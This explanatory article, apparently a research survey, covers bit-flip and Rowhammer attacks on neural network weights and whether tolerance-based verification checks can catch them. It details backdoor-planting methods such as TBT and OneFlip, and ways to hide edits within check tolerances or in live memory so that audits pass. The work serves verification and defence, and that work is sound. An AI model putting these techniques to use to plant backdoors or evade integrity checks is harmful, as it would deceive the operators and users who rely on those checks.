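# Small Edits That Change What a Model Does, and Whether Tolerance-Based Checks Can Catch Them

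## What is being compared, and what counts as a small change

A neural network's behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, a long list of stored numbers. The code around them is short and differs little between models of the same family. So when a company or regulator approves a model for use, it approves a particular set of weights. Checking later whether a running model is the approved one means comparing either the weights or the results computed from them.

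Researchers have found that changing a few stored bits, or changing very many weights by a tiny amount, can make a network give wrong answers on inputs an attacker chooses while it handles ordinary inputs about as well as before. Runs of the same model on different machines often differ in their last digits even when nobody has tampered with it, so many comparisons have to allow some difference. Whether a harmful edit fits within that allowance depends on how "small" is defined, and an edit can be small by one definition and large by another.

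### Weights, layers and activations

A network does its work in layers. A layer receives a list of numbers, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the products, often adds one more stored number (the bias, *b*), and puts the sum through a simple function *f*:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result *a* is an activation, an intermediate number that the network computes from an input and passes to the next layer. The network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has about eight billion weights, and a single activation in a model of that size can be the sum of several thousand products.

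Weights are stored numbers, so copying a file does not change them. Activations have to be computed, and computer arithmetic involves rounding, which causes most of the difficulty with checks.

### What one flipped bit does

Training mostly happens in floating point, the computer's version of scientific notation. The standard 32-bit format, float32, spends one bit on the sign, eight on an exponent *e* and 23 on a fraction. The value is

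(−1)^sign × 2^(e−127) × 1.fraction

Flipping one bit of a weight, which turns a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse, can change its value slightly or enormously, depending on the bit. For example, the weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, with a stored exponent of 126. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to 0.75000006. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes the exponent to 254 and the weight to 1.5 × 2¹²⁷, or about 2.6 × 10³⁸.

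*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for bit flips in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models that keeps float32's eight exponent bits and cuts the fraction to seven. Flipping one fraction bit changes a value by at most half its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the value by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on up to 2¹²⁸, depending on the bit's position. Changing an exponent bit from 0 to 1 enlarges the weight, while changing it from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the weight's original size. For example, flipping the second-highest exponent bit of 0.75 leaves about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which effectively deletes the weight.

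The top exponent bit is the dangerous one because every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 there, and most trained weights are far smaller than 2. For weights between 1 and 2 the flip yields an exponent of all ones, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". (Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, give about 3.1 × 10³⁸ as the result of this flip on 1.5. By the rules of float32 the result is not a number at all.)

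Many deployed models quantise most of their weights instead of storing them in floating point. Quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of a few allowed values so that it takes fewer bits to store. In the usual 8-bit scheme, the computer stores each weight as a code, a whole number between −128 and 127, and multiplies the code by a scale that a group of weights shares. The scale is also the quantisation step, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. The top bit of the code counts as −128, so flipping it in code 3 (00000011) gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. With a step of 0.004, the flip changes the weight from 0.012 to −0.5.

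That is a big jump, but a single bit flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, roughly the size of the largest weight the scale allows.

| Format | Weight before | After flipping the lowest bit | After the most damaging flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.75 | 0.75000006 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 0.75 | 0.7539 | 2.6 × 10³⁸ |
| float16 (5 exponent bits, 10 fraction bits) | 0.75 | 0.7505 | 49,152 |
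| 8-bit integer, step 0.004 | 0.012 (code 3) | 0.008 (code 2) | −0.5 (code −125) |
| 4-bit block element, scale 2⁻⁸ | 0.0059 (code 1.5) | 0.0039 (code 1) | 0.023 (code 6) |

*MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues, 2026) describes two formats of the kind in the 4-bit row, MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4. Both store each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a sign, times a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights. A block has 32 weights in MXFP4 and 16 in NVFP4. A flip inside a single weight is therefore mild. But the scale is also stored, and in MXFP4 it is an 8-bit power of two, so a flip of its top bit can multiply all 32 weights in the block by 2¹²⁸. One flipped bit can also change a whole block in the compression scheme from *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026), which stores no individual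 weights. The decoder regenerates each block of eight from a short seed and a few coefficients, so a flipped seed bit disturbs the whole block.

Quantised models also contain some numbers stored in more than 8 bits. As Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, image classifiers with 8-bit weights usually keep their biases as 32-bit integers, and language models often keep their normalisation weights, which rescale activations between layers, in float32. The ceiling of 128 steps does not apply to these. Across six quantised classifiers, the average squared change in output scores was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a random bit flip in a typical list of biases as for one in a typical list of 8-bit weights. Biases and normalisation weights are a small share of the file, so random sampling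 will mostly miss them.

Experiments on whole models agree with the arithmetic. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) injected errors into language models while they ran. In float16 the effects of most flips faded, but flips in the top exponent bit left one model with about 63% accuracy on a test of yes-or-no questions, compared with 80% to 93% for flips elsewhere. It also found that models recovered best in quantised integer formats, followed by float16, float32 and finally bfloat16, in which half the bits are exponent bits. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt image classifiers stored in a memory chip. After a single pulse the floating-point versions had lost nearly all their accuracy, while the 8-bit version of one larger network still classified about 70% of images correctly.

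### Four measures of an edit

Call the weights of the reference model, the approved copy, *w*, and the weights of the copy under examination *v*. The difference *d* = *v* − *w* is a list with one entry per weight. Four numbers commonly summarise it:

- the number of weights changed, which counts the entries of *d* that are not zero
- the largest single change, max |dᵢ|
- the Euclidean norm, √(d₁² + d₂² + …), which is the straight-line distance between the two copies if each is a point in a space with one axis per weight
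- the relative norm, which is the Euclidean norm of *d* divided by that of *w*

In a model with a billion weights of typical size 0.01, the norm of *w* is about 316. Flipping the top bit of a single 8-bit code, as above, moves one weight by 0.512. Another edit might move every weight by 0.0001, or 1% of the typical size.

| Measure | One bit flipped in one weight | Every weight nudged |
|---|---|---|
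| Weights changed | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Largest single change | 0.512 | 0.0001 |
| Euclidean norm | 0.512 | 3.16 |
| Relative norm | 0.16% | 1% |

The nudge's largest single change is about 5,000 times smaller than the flip's, but its Euclidean norm is six times larger. A threshold on any one of these measures will therefore be strict about one kind of edit and lax about the other.

The relative change also depends on how much of the model each norm covers. In a layer of a million weights, the norm of *w* is only 10, so the flipped weight alone changes the layer by 5%, while the nudge still changes it by 1%. Over the whole model, the relative change from the flip is tiny. Rounding the same billion weights from float32 to bfloat16, a routine conversion, gives a relative change of roughly 0.15%. If a check compares whole models by relative norm, and its threshold lets legitimate conversions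 pass with a little room to spare, the flipped weight will pass too.

A few-bit edit changes one or a handful of weights, each of which may change by a large amount. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) defines an attack by the maximum number of parameters the attacker can change and the maximum number of bits that can flip in each. The new values need not be extreme. Infinite or enormous weights tend to crash a model or visibly damage its output, so they are no use to an attacker who wants to stay hidden. *TFL* (2026), a method for making a language model go wrong on chosen inputs, accepts a flip only if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights already in that layer. Scanning such a model for abnormal values therefore finds nothing, but comparing it with the reference model weight by weight reveals a handful of clear mismatches.

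A spread edit changes many weights by a small amount each. It can have a large effect because each activation is a sum of many products. Suppose an activation adds up 4,096 products, and the incoming numbers are all about 1 in size, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves every weight by 0.0001 in whichever direction raises the sum for one particular input, the sum rises by about 0.41. If rounding moves every weight by 0.0001 in effectively random directions, the changes mostly cancel and the sum typically shifts by about 0.006. The attacker's edit has about 64 times the effect on that input, but all four measures are identical for the two edits.

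### Backdoors and how people score them

The edits that matter most for a checker leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured patch in the corner of a photograph or an odd phrase in a prompt. Attackers can plant a backdoor during training or, as Breier and colleagues note, after deployment, for example by inducing faults in memory.

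Two percentages describe the result of an attack. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended wrong output. For a backdoor, this is usually the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's answer. An effective backdoor barely changes clean accuracy and brings the success rate close to 100%, so running a standard test set on a suspect model gives very little evidence of whether it has a backdoor.

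Success rates from different papers do not always measure the same thing. Abumandour and colleagues, who study plain sabotage, count a run as successful when the model does no better than always giving the most common answer, which users would notice quickly. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), whose system *TAO* checks computations that someone else has carried out, count an attempt as successful only if it both flips the model's answer to a chosen wrong one and keeps every deviation within the check's limits. Their definition is the closest of these to the problem a checker faces.

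### Why honest runs disagree

After every floating-point addition the computer rounds the result to a number that the format can hold. The order of the additions therefore affects the answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay from an AI company, has an extreme case:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small beside 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses less extreme numbers: 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. Added in that order, they give the number closest to 0.2 that the format can represent. Adding 0.2 before −0.1 gives the next number up. The gap between the two totals is about 0.000000015 in float32. In bfloat16 it is about 0.001, which is half a percent of the total and exactly the change produced by flipping the last fraction bit of the stored 0.2.

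Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large models, split long sums into pieces and combine the partial totals, and the split is not always the same. Thinking Machines repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits each time, which suggests that random timing inside the chip is not the cause. The result did change with the batch size, the number of requests the machine handles together, which on a busy server depends on how many other people are using it. Results can also vary with the hardware. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), NVIDIA's libraries choose among many routines for the same multiplication partly by chip type, and the chips' matrix units round internally in undocumented ways that differ between generations. Whole numbers avoid this problem because they add up to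 the same total in any order, as long as the total fits. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that the choice of routine does not affect the results of 8-bit models on ARM processors.

These differences between honest runs are benign numerical error. Their origin is benign, but they can have visible effects. Yuan and colleagues ran language models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). For one reasoning model in bfloat16, the score on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. In float32, the score did not vary. The two most probable tokens are often nearly tied, so a difference in the last digits can swap them, and the model then continues a different text from that token on.

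### Exact checks and tolerance checks

An exact check fails if a single bit differs. In practice, people compare cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing any bit of a file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Exact checks suit stored copies of the weights, because an honest copy should be identical to the original. They can also work for whole runs. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify the outputs of language models, notes that with deterministic routines and the same hardware and software, a verifier can re-run the model once and check for an exact match. Real deployments tend to mix GPU types and software, so exact checks fail honest operators there.

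A tolerance check passes if the difference between a copy and the reference model stays below a set threshold. People use it on activations and outputs, and also on weights when a legitimate conversion, such as quantisation, should have changed them. Yao and colleagues combine exact and tolerance checks. They use a hash-based commitment to fix the weights exactly, but require the results of each operation to agree only within limits. They measure disagreement both as absolute error, |a − b|, and as relative error, |a − b| / (|a| + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The distinction matters because an absolute error of 0.001 is negligible on an activation of 100 but ten times the size of an activation of 0.0001.

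The threshold has to be wide enough to allow benign numerical error, so any change within it passes, whatever the cause. In the bfloat16 sum above, reordering the terms shifts the total by about 0.001. A check that accepts this shift also accepts a deliberate edit that changes the total by the same amount.

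## Deciding who could change the weights, and when

A check reads a particular copy of the weights, and a model in service has several. The developer publishes a file, which somebody usually converts to a smaller format. When a server starts, it loads the converted file into main memory and in most cases copies it to the memory of a GPU, where the provider's software uses it to run the model. Someone can edit the weights at any of these stages, and a check that reads an earlier copy will miss the edit.

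| Where the edit enters | Who could make it | What a check has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Published file | Anyone who can write to the download site, or the developer | The file as it arrived |
| Conversion to a smaller format | Whoever runs the converter, or wrote it | The converted file |
| Memory after loading | Another user of the same hardware, or an intruder | The weights in memory while the model is serving |
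| Provider's software | The provider, or an intruder | The program code and address tables in memory, or the model's results |

### Files and the people who handle them

The published file is easy to check, because a hash shows whether two copies are identical. The hash should come from whoever approved the model, since an attacker who can swap a file on a download site can often swap the hash printed beside it. A matching hash proves only that the file is identical to the approved one. *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) mentions outsourced training and doctored training code as known ways to plant a backdoor. If that happened before approval, the reference model contains the backdoor, and every later comparison against it will pass.

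Quantisation changes nearly every weight, so the original file's hash can't be used to check the converted file. A checker who has the approved weights and the exact converter can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Otherwise the comparison needs a tolerance, and whoever ran the converter can try to hide an edit within that tolerance.

The threat to check for depends on whom the checker distrusts. A dishonest provider can show an inspector the right file and load a different one, so it has no need to tamper with memory chips. If the provider's own software reports the hash, the hash is only as trustworthy as that software. An honest provider worries instead that somebody else's program on the same machine might alter a correctly loaded model.

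### A clean file and a corrupted copy

After a program reads a file, the operating system usually keeps a copy in spare memory so that the next read is faster. Tol and colleagues used a hardware fault to flip bits in such a copy of a model's weights. The operating system did not register this as a change to the file, so it never wrote the damage back to disk and kept giving the damaged copy to any program that read the weights.

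The result of a hash therefore depends on when and where someone computes it. Rehashing the file on the same machine may read the damaged copy and give a mismatch, but the hash will match again after a restart. If the fault happened in the GPU's copy of the weights, hashing the file will never detect it.

*ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for audits. The attack changes only the copy of the model in memory, so an auditor who reloads the model from disk examines a clean copy, and tools that scan for backdoors find nothing. The auditor has to read the live copy, which requires access to a machine while it serves customers.

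### Rowhammer and its limits

The usual way to cause such faults without privileged access is Rowhammer, which researchers first described in 2014. Computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells packed into rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row, generally every 64 milliseconds in main memory. If a program accesses one row over and over, the electrical disturbance makes cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. Some of them lose their charge before the next refresh, and their bits flip. The program accesses only its own data, but it must run on a machine where it shares memory chips with the victim.

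But an attacker can flip only some bits. When Tol and colleagues tested 128 megabytes of DDR3, an older type of memory, they found 381,962 cells that would flip, or 0.036% of the total. Each of these cells flips in only one direction, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. To flip a particular bit of a weight, the attacker has to get the model's data into memory so that the bit lands on a cell that flips in the right direction.

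Memory comes in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Tol and colleagues estimated the chance that at least one of the 32,768 pages in their test area had weak cells at every position the attacker needed. The chance was close to 100% for one position, about 3% for two positions on the same page, and about 0.003% for three. These figures overstate the attacker's chances, because they assume 34 weak cells per page, although the total above works out at about 12, and they count cells that flip in either direction. Tol and colleagues concluded that an attacker should plan on flipping one chosen bit per page.

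The limit of one flip per page defeated the earlier backdoor methods that Tol and colleagues tested. One method retrained a whole classifier, ResNet-20, to respond to a trigger, and needed 172,891 flips. Only 33 of them were possible in the memory, and the attack success rate was under 3%. Another method needed only 44 flips, but they all fell on one page, so only one was possible. Tol and colleagues then searched for a backdoor that used at most one flip per page (the next section covers how attackers find the bits worth flipping). On ResNet-20, which sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, 10 flips out of 2.2 million bits gave a success rate of 94.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.2%. A larger classifier with a thousand classes needed 1,475 flips to reach 90%, and its clean accuracy dropped by almost seven points.

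Small models get some protection from their size. *DeepHammer* (2020), an attack that destroys a model's accuracy, narrowly missed its goal on ResNet-20 when only 1% of the weak cells it had found were available. The paper attributes this to the network's small size, since ResNet-20 with 8-bit weights fills fewer than 70 memory pages. A language model with eight billion 16-bit weights fills about four million, so a shortage of weak cells would protect it much less.

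### Unintended flips, and what they do to stealth

Accessing a row repeatedly flips all the weak cells nearby, including ones the attacker doesn't want to flip. Tol and colleagues counted only the planned flips when they scored their attack. Roy and colleagues ran attacks on real DDR4 memory, a newer type, and counted every flip. Their three memory modules, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, had at least one weak cell in 7%, 37% and 61% of pages, respectively.

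They re-ran *Don't Knock*, a 2023 attack that also plans one flip per page. Against VGG-16, a larger classifier, it needed 95 to 112 pages but caused 539 flips on the least vulnerable module and about 3,400 on each of the others. Its success rate was about 63%. *OneFlip*, which plans a single flip in a model with 32-bit weights, did more harm to ordinary accuracy, reducing VGG-16's from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on the three modules.

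Roy and colleagues' own method accounts for the unwanted flips from the start. It measures which cells flip on the given module, then searches for a placement of the model's pages where all the flips together produce the backdoor without ruining accuracy. It succeeded close to 90% of the time on all three modules, for both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, with clean accuracy above 83%. The 8-bit versions needed between 70 and 434 flips.

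The untouched models scored between 90% and 94%, so the attack lowers clean accuracy by roughly two to eight points, which is a lot for a backdoor that is supposed to stay hidden. On 10,000 test images, chance alone moves a score of 90% by about 0.3 points, so anyone who runs a standard test set on the live copy and knows the original score will notice the loss. Even 1,000 labelled images would expose a loss of five points. Users are less likely to notice, because they would see only a few extra mistakes in every hundred answers and have no score to compare with. Auditors who reload the file instead of testing the running model will not see the loss either.

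The success rate also overstates the effect of the flips, because the trigger works partly on its own. The trigger is a patch covering about a tenth of the picture, with a pattern that Roy and colleagues optimised. On ResNet-20, the patch alone, with no weight changed, produced the attacker's answer 49% of the time for 32-bit weights and 62% for 8-bit weights.

As a defence, Roy and colleagues suggest testing the memory in advance and keeping model weights off every page with a weak cell. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy and reduced the success rate to what the patch achieves alone. It also makes 37% of that module unusable for weights.

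### Graphics memory

For years, nobody had shown Rowhammer flips in GPUs' own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first on an NVIDIA card, the RTX A6000, and used them to degrade the accuracy of neural networks. They found 16 flips per gigabyte. In July 2025, NVIDIA responded that enabling error correction on the card mitigated the problem (The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026).

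Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that the hardware uses to check whether data has changed. The A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to repair one flipped bit and to detect two. Three flipped bits can look the same as one flipped bit somewhere else. The hardware then flips that fourth, correct bit and records a successful correction.

Attackers meanwhile turned to the GPU's page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory. A flip in a page table can give a program access to memory that belongs to somebody else, or to the tables themselves. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports two such attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that took control of the whole computer. Both worked only with the machine's IOMMU off, a unit that limits which parts of main memory a device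 can reach. A third attack, announced on April 3, worked with the IOMMU on. All three still produced too few flips to get past ECC.

That changed in August 2026 with GPUThor, from the University of Toronto. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way to disturb the target rows much harder than earlier GPU attacks had, and got these results:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte, ECC off | Result with ECC on |
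|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | not tested |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | not tested |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | not tested |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 94 detected but uncorrectable errors, 1 silent error |

The first three cards were in a cloud whose operator did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper shows it only for the A6000. Testing the A6000 took about a day for each of four memory banks, and uncorrectable errors came about once an hour. These errors are hard to miss because each one kills every program on the card and forces a reset. The silent error came from three flipped bits.

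Lin and colleagues gained full control of the host computer in two ways with ECC on. The first used a silent error and worked even with the IOMMU on. The second used a detected double error and needed the IOMMU off. It worked because programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the hardware detects the error. In both cases the attacker must already be able to run a program on the GPU, and the demonstration assumed a machine with a single tenant. Finding usable flips took about four days, and the final step took under two minutes.

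One silent error in roughly four days is far fewer than the dozens of well-placed flips Roy and colleagues needed, so ECC still makes it very hard to flip chosen weights directly on this card. But an attacker who controls the page tables can write any value to any weight, regardless of which cells can flip or in which direction.

Lin and colleagues reported the attack to NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business on April 29, 2026. NVIDIA asked them to keep it confidential until August 25, then published a notice on August 21. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, summarises the notice as recommending that operators turn on ECC and IOMMU isolation together, monitor memory errors, review who shares each GPU and prefer data-centre products where assurance matters. Neither ECC alone nor a driver update is a complete fix. NVIDIA says a properly configured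 IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. That fits the double-error route better than the silent route, which succeeded with the IOMMU on.

Monitoring can help because a burst of corrected errors is a sign of an attack. But the log also records a triple flip as a corrected error, and the A6000's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

Lin and colleagues found no flips on several other cards: the RTX 3080 Mobile, RTX 4090, A10, A30, L4, L40 and the newer "Ada" workstation series. They tested about one gigabyte of memory on each. They suggest that the cards may have different built-in defences, which only a more sophisticated attack would get past, or that their memory may not be vulnerable to Rowhammer. However, TechSpot reports that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech had used Rowhammer on Ada-generation cards to gain control of Linux machines. Lin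 and colleagues also point out that the A100, a server card, relies on error correction of the same strength, so triple flips would get past it too, but they did not show any flips on an A100.

### Programs as targets

An attacker can change the program that runs a model instead of changing its weights. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, a 2025 security conference paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied models that a compiler has turned into standalone programs, which hold the weights in one section and the model's structure, as machine instructions, in another. They flipped bits only in the instructions, and on DDR4 memory an average of 1.4 flips reduced a classifier to random guessing. Quantised models, which usually take more flips to break, were no more resistant.

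The attackers did not need to know the weights. Models with the same structure but different weights often share vulnerable bits, so an attacker can compile a few such models, find their vulnerable bits, and try the same bits in the victim. The attack leaves every weight unchanged, so a comparison of weights passes even if it reads them from live memory.

The same thing can happen to the libraries that most models share. *GPUBreach* (2026), the attack that worked with the IOMMU on, altered a single branch instruction (one that decides which code runs next) in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix multiplication library. Accuracy fell in every model that used the library on that GPU, and running time changed by less than 6.6%. Finding a suitable branch took some skill, since a thousand random attempts over 24 hours failed. Ordinary users cannot read the code on the GPU, so they would have trouble detecting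 the change.

Someone could also alter the page table entry for a block of weights, so that the model reads those weights from a different place while the original block stays unchanged. A check that reads the original location directly will find nothing wrong. The checker has to look up the weights through the same page table, and at the same time, as the program that uses them.

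## Edits of a few bits in image classifiers

Flipping a few chosen bits can ruin a quantised classifier, even though random flips hardly hurt it. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, tested an 8-bit ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when they flipped 100 random bits. Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million lowered it from about 70% to 0.1%, the accuracy of random guessing.

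### Finding the bits that matter

Trying every bit would mean running the network 93 million times to choose a single flip. Attackers avoid this by using the gradient, which is also used in training. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse, changes when each weight changes. Training uses the gradient to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and attackers use it to find changes that raise the loss.

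The gradient of a weight also gives a gradient for each of its bits. The bits of an 8-bit weight add up to its code:

code = −128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀

where each b is 0 or 1. Turning b₆ from 0 to 1 moves the weight by 64 steps, so the loss should change by roughly 64 × step × the weight's gradient. The high bits therefore matter most. Direction matters too, because a bit that is already 1 can only become 0, and that helps the attacker only if it raises the loss.

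This estimate treats the loss as a straight line, which is reasonable for a tiny change but unreliable for a jump of 64 steps. So Rakin and colleagues use the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, which they then test. Each round of their progressive bit search goes like this:

1. Run a small batch of images (256 for ImageNet) and compute the gradient of every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, measure the loss, and undo the flip.
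3. Flip for good the bit that raised the loss most in any layer.
4. Compute new gradients on the damaged network and start again.

ResNet-18 has about twenty layers with weights, so a round takes about twenty trial runs. The attacker doesn't need labelled images, because the loss measures how much the damage changes the network's outputs.

Larger networks were no safer. ResNet-50 has twice as many bits as ResNet-18, but it collapsed after 11 flips. Coarser quantisation didn't help either. On CIFAR-10, networks with 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights mostly failed after fewer than 20 flips. Breaking the float32 version of ResNet-18 required no search, because flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight was enough.

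In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, 20 bit flips confined to the first layer reduced accuracy to 10%, while 20 confined to the last layer left it at 85%. An error in the first layer passes through all the later layers and can grow on the way, but an error in the last layer changes the score of only one class. Flips in the last layer are therefore better suited to planting a fault that shows up only on certain inputs than to causing a collapse in accuracy.

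### Collapse, one chosen input, or a backdoor

Dong, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, sort bit-flip attacks by the attacker's goal. Some attacks aim to make the network fail generally, which is the easiest to notice because it shows up on any test set. Others aim to make the network misclassify one particular input, such as a photograph of a certain person, and behave normally otherwise. A backdoor can affect more inputs, since it works on any that carry the trigger.

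An attack on one chosen input is very hard to find by testing, because the input is an ordinary picture with no odd pattern to look for, and a test set will almost certainly not contain it. Dong and colleagues measured an existing attack of this kind, TA-LBF, on an 8-bit ResNet-34 for ImageNet. It needed about seven bit flips on average and lowered accuracy from 73.14% to 73.03%.

*Versatile Weight Attack via Flipping Limited Bits* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the two stealthy aims, misclassifying a single picture and planting a backdoor, as versions of one optimisation problem. One term rewards the wrong answer the attacker wants, and another keeps ordinary answers as they were. Every bit must be 0 or 1, and the attacker may change only a few. For a backdoor, the attacker changes the first term and adjusts a trigger at the same time as the bits.

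### Targeted Bit Trojan

*TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) describes Targeted Bit Trojan, an early method for planting a backdoor this way. It works on the last layer of an 8-bit classifier. That layer has one row of weights per class. A class's score is the sum of the incoming activations, each multiplied by its weight in that class's row, and the network picks the class with the highest score. In ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 512 neurons (units that each produce one activation) feed ten classes, so the layer has 5,120 weights.

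The attacker first picks a target class and ranks the 512 weights in its row by gradient. The neurons whose weights rank highest have the most influence on that class's score.

Rakin and colleagues next make the trigger, before changing any weights. They start with a patch covering about a tenth of the picture and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the chosen neurons all produce activations near 10, far above normal.

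Then they retrain only the chosen weights on a small batch of images. The loss penalises wrong answers on clean images and any answer except the target class on images with the patch. The bits to flip are those that differ between the old and new 8-bit codes.

A simple example shows why this can work. Suppose the attacker chooses 24 neurons and raises the weight from each one to the target class by 0.1. If each neuron outputs 10 on an image with the patch, the target class's score rises by 24 points. If each outputs 0.5 on an ordinary image, the score rises by only 1.2, but that still changes some close decisions and lowers accuracy.

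Rakin and colleagues flipped 84 bits in 24 weights, after which the network classified 92% of CIFAR-10 test images with the patch as the target class. This is the result highlighted in their abstract, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 82.3%. With 413 flips in 97 weights, clean accuracy was 89.1% and the success rate was 93%. Success ranged from 81% to 99% depending on the target class, though moving the patch to another corner or the centre helped with the difficult classes. The attack did better on ImageNet, where changing 150 weights gave 99.98% success and 69.1% accuracy, compared with about 69.5% for the unmodified 8-bit network.

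All these flips fall within one 512-byte row, which spans at most two memory pages, and Rowhammer can rarely flip more than one chosen bit per page. Later work therefore tried to spread the flips out or use fewer of them. The defence paper *Aegis* (2023) describes one successor, ProFlip, that can flip bits in any layer.

### OneFlip

Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of bit flips to one with OneFlip, an attack on float32 (often called full-precision) models. The attacker reverses the usual order by first picking a useful bit to flip and then building a trigger to suit it.

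The bit has to change its weight by a moderate amount. Li and colleagues set each last-layer weight of a ResNet-18 to values from 1 to 40, one weight at a time. Many weights could take a value between 1 and 30 without hurting accuracy, but far fewer could take 40. That rules out the top exponent bit, which would make the weight enormous, and the fraction bits, which change it too little. Among the other exponent bits, the best case is in a positive weight whose exponent starts with 0 and has exactly one other 0. Flipping that other 0 always gives 01111111, the exponent for values between 1 and 2.

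| Weight before | Exponent bits before | The flip multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 01111110 | 2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 01111101 | 4 |
| 0.0625 to 0.125 | 01111011 | 16 |
| 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 01110111 | 256 |

Take a weight of 0.375, or 1.5 × 2⁻². Its stored exponent is 125, or 01111101 in binary. Flipping the second-lowest bit gives 01111111, or 127, so the weight becomes 1.5 × 2⁰ = 1.5. This weight connects one neuron to the target class. Li and colleagues illustrate the attack with a neuron that produces 0.1 on an ordinary image and 10 on an image with the trigger. With those values, the neuron adds the following to the target class's score:

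| Image | Activation | Before the flip | After the flip | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| With trigger | 10 | 3.75 | 15 | 11.25 |

On the ordinary image, the flip changes the answer only if the target class was within 0.11 points of winning. With the trigger, this neuron adds 15 points to the target class's score. It also feeds the other classes, but through weights that are still small, so a class with a weight of 0.2 gets 2 points.

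Some ordinary images do excite the neuron, and the flip has a larger effect on those. Li and colleagues therefore flip each eligible weight in a copy of the model and keep only the weights whose flips lower accuracy by at most 0.1 points on 1,024 sample images.

They then build the trigger. If *x* is the image, *Δ* a pattern of pixels and *m* a mask that sets how strongly the pattern shows at each point, the altered image is

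x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Gradient descent adjusts *m* and *Δ* together so that the chosen neuron dominates the second-to-last layer. A penalty on the size of *m* keeps the pattern faint. Finally, Li and colleagues discard every weight-trigger pair that fails on any of their sample.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy before | Points lost | Attack success rate | Eligible last-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
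| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 789 of 5,120 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 1,618 of 22,016 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 6,898 of 51,200 |
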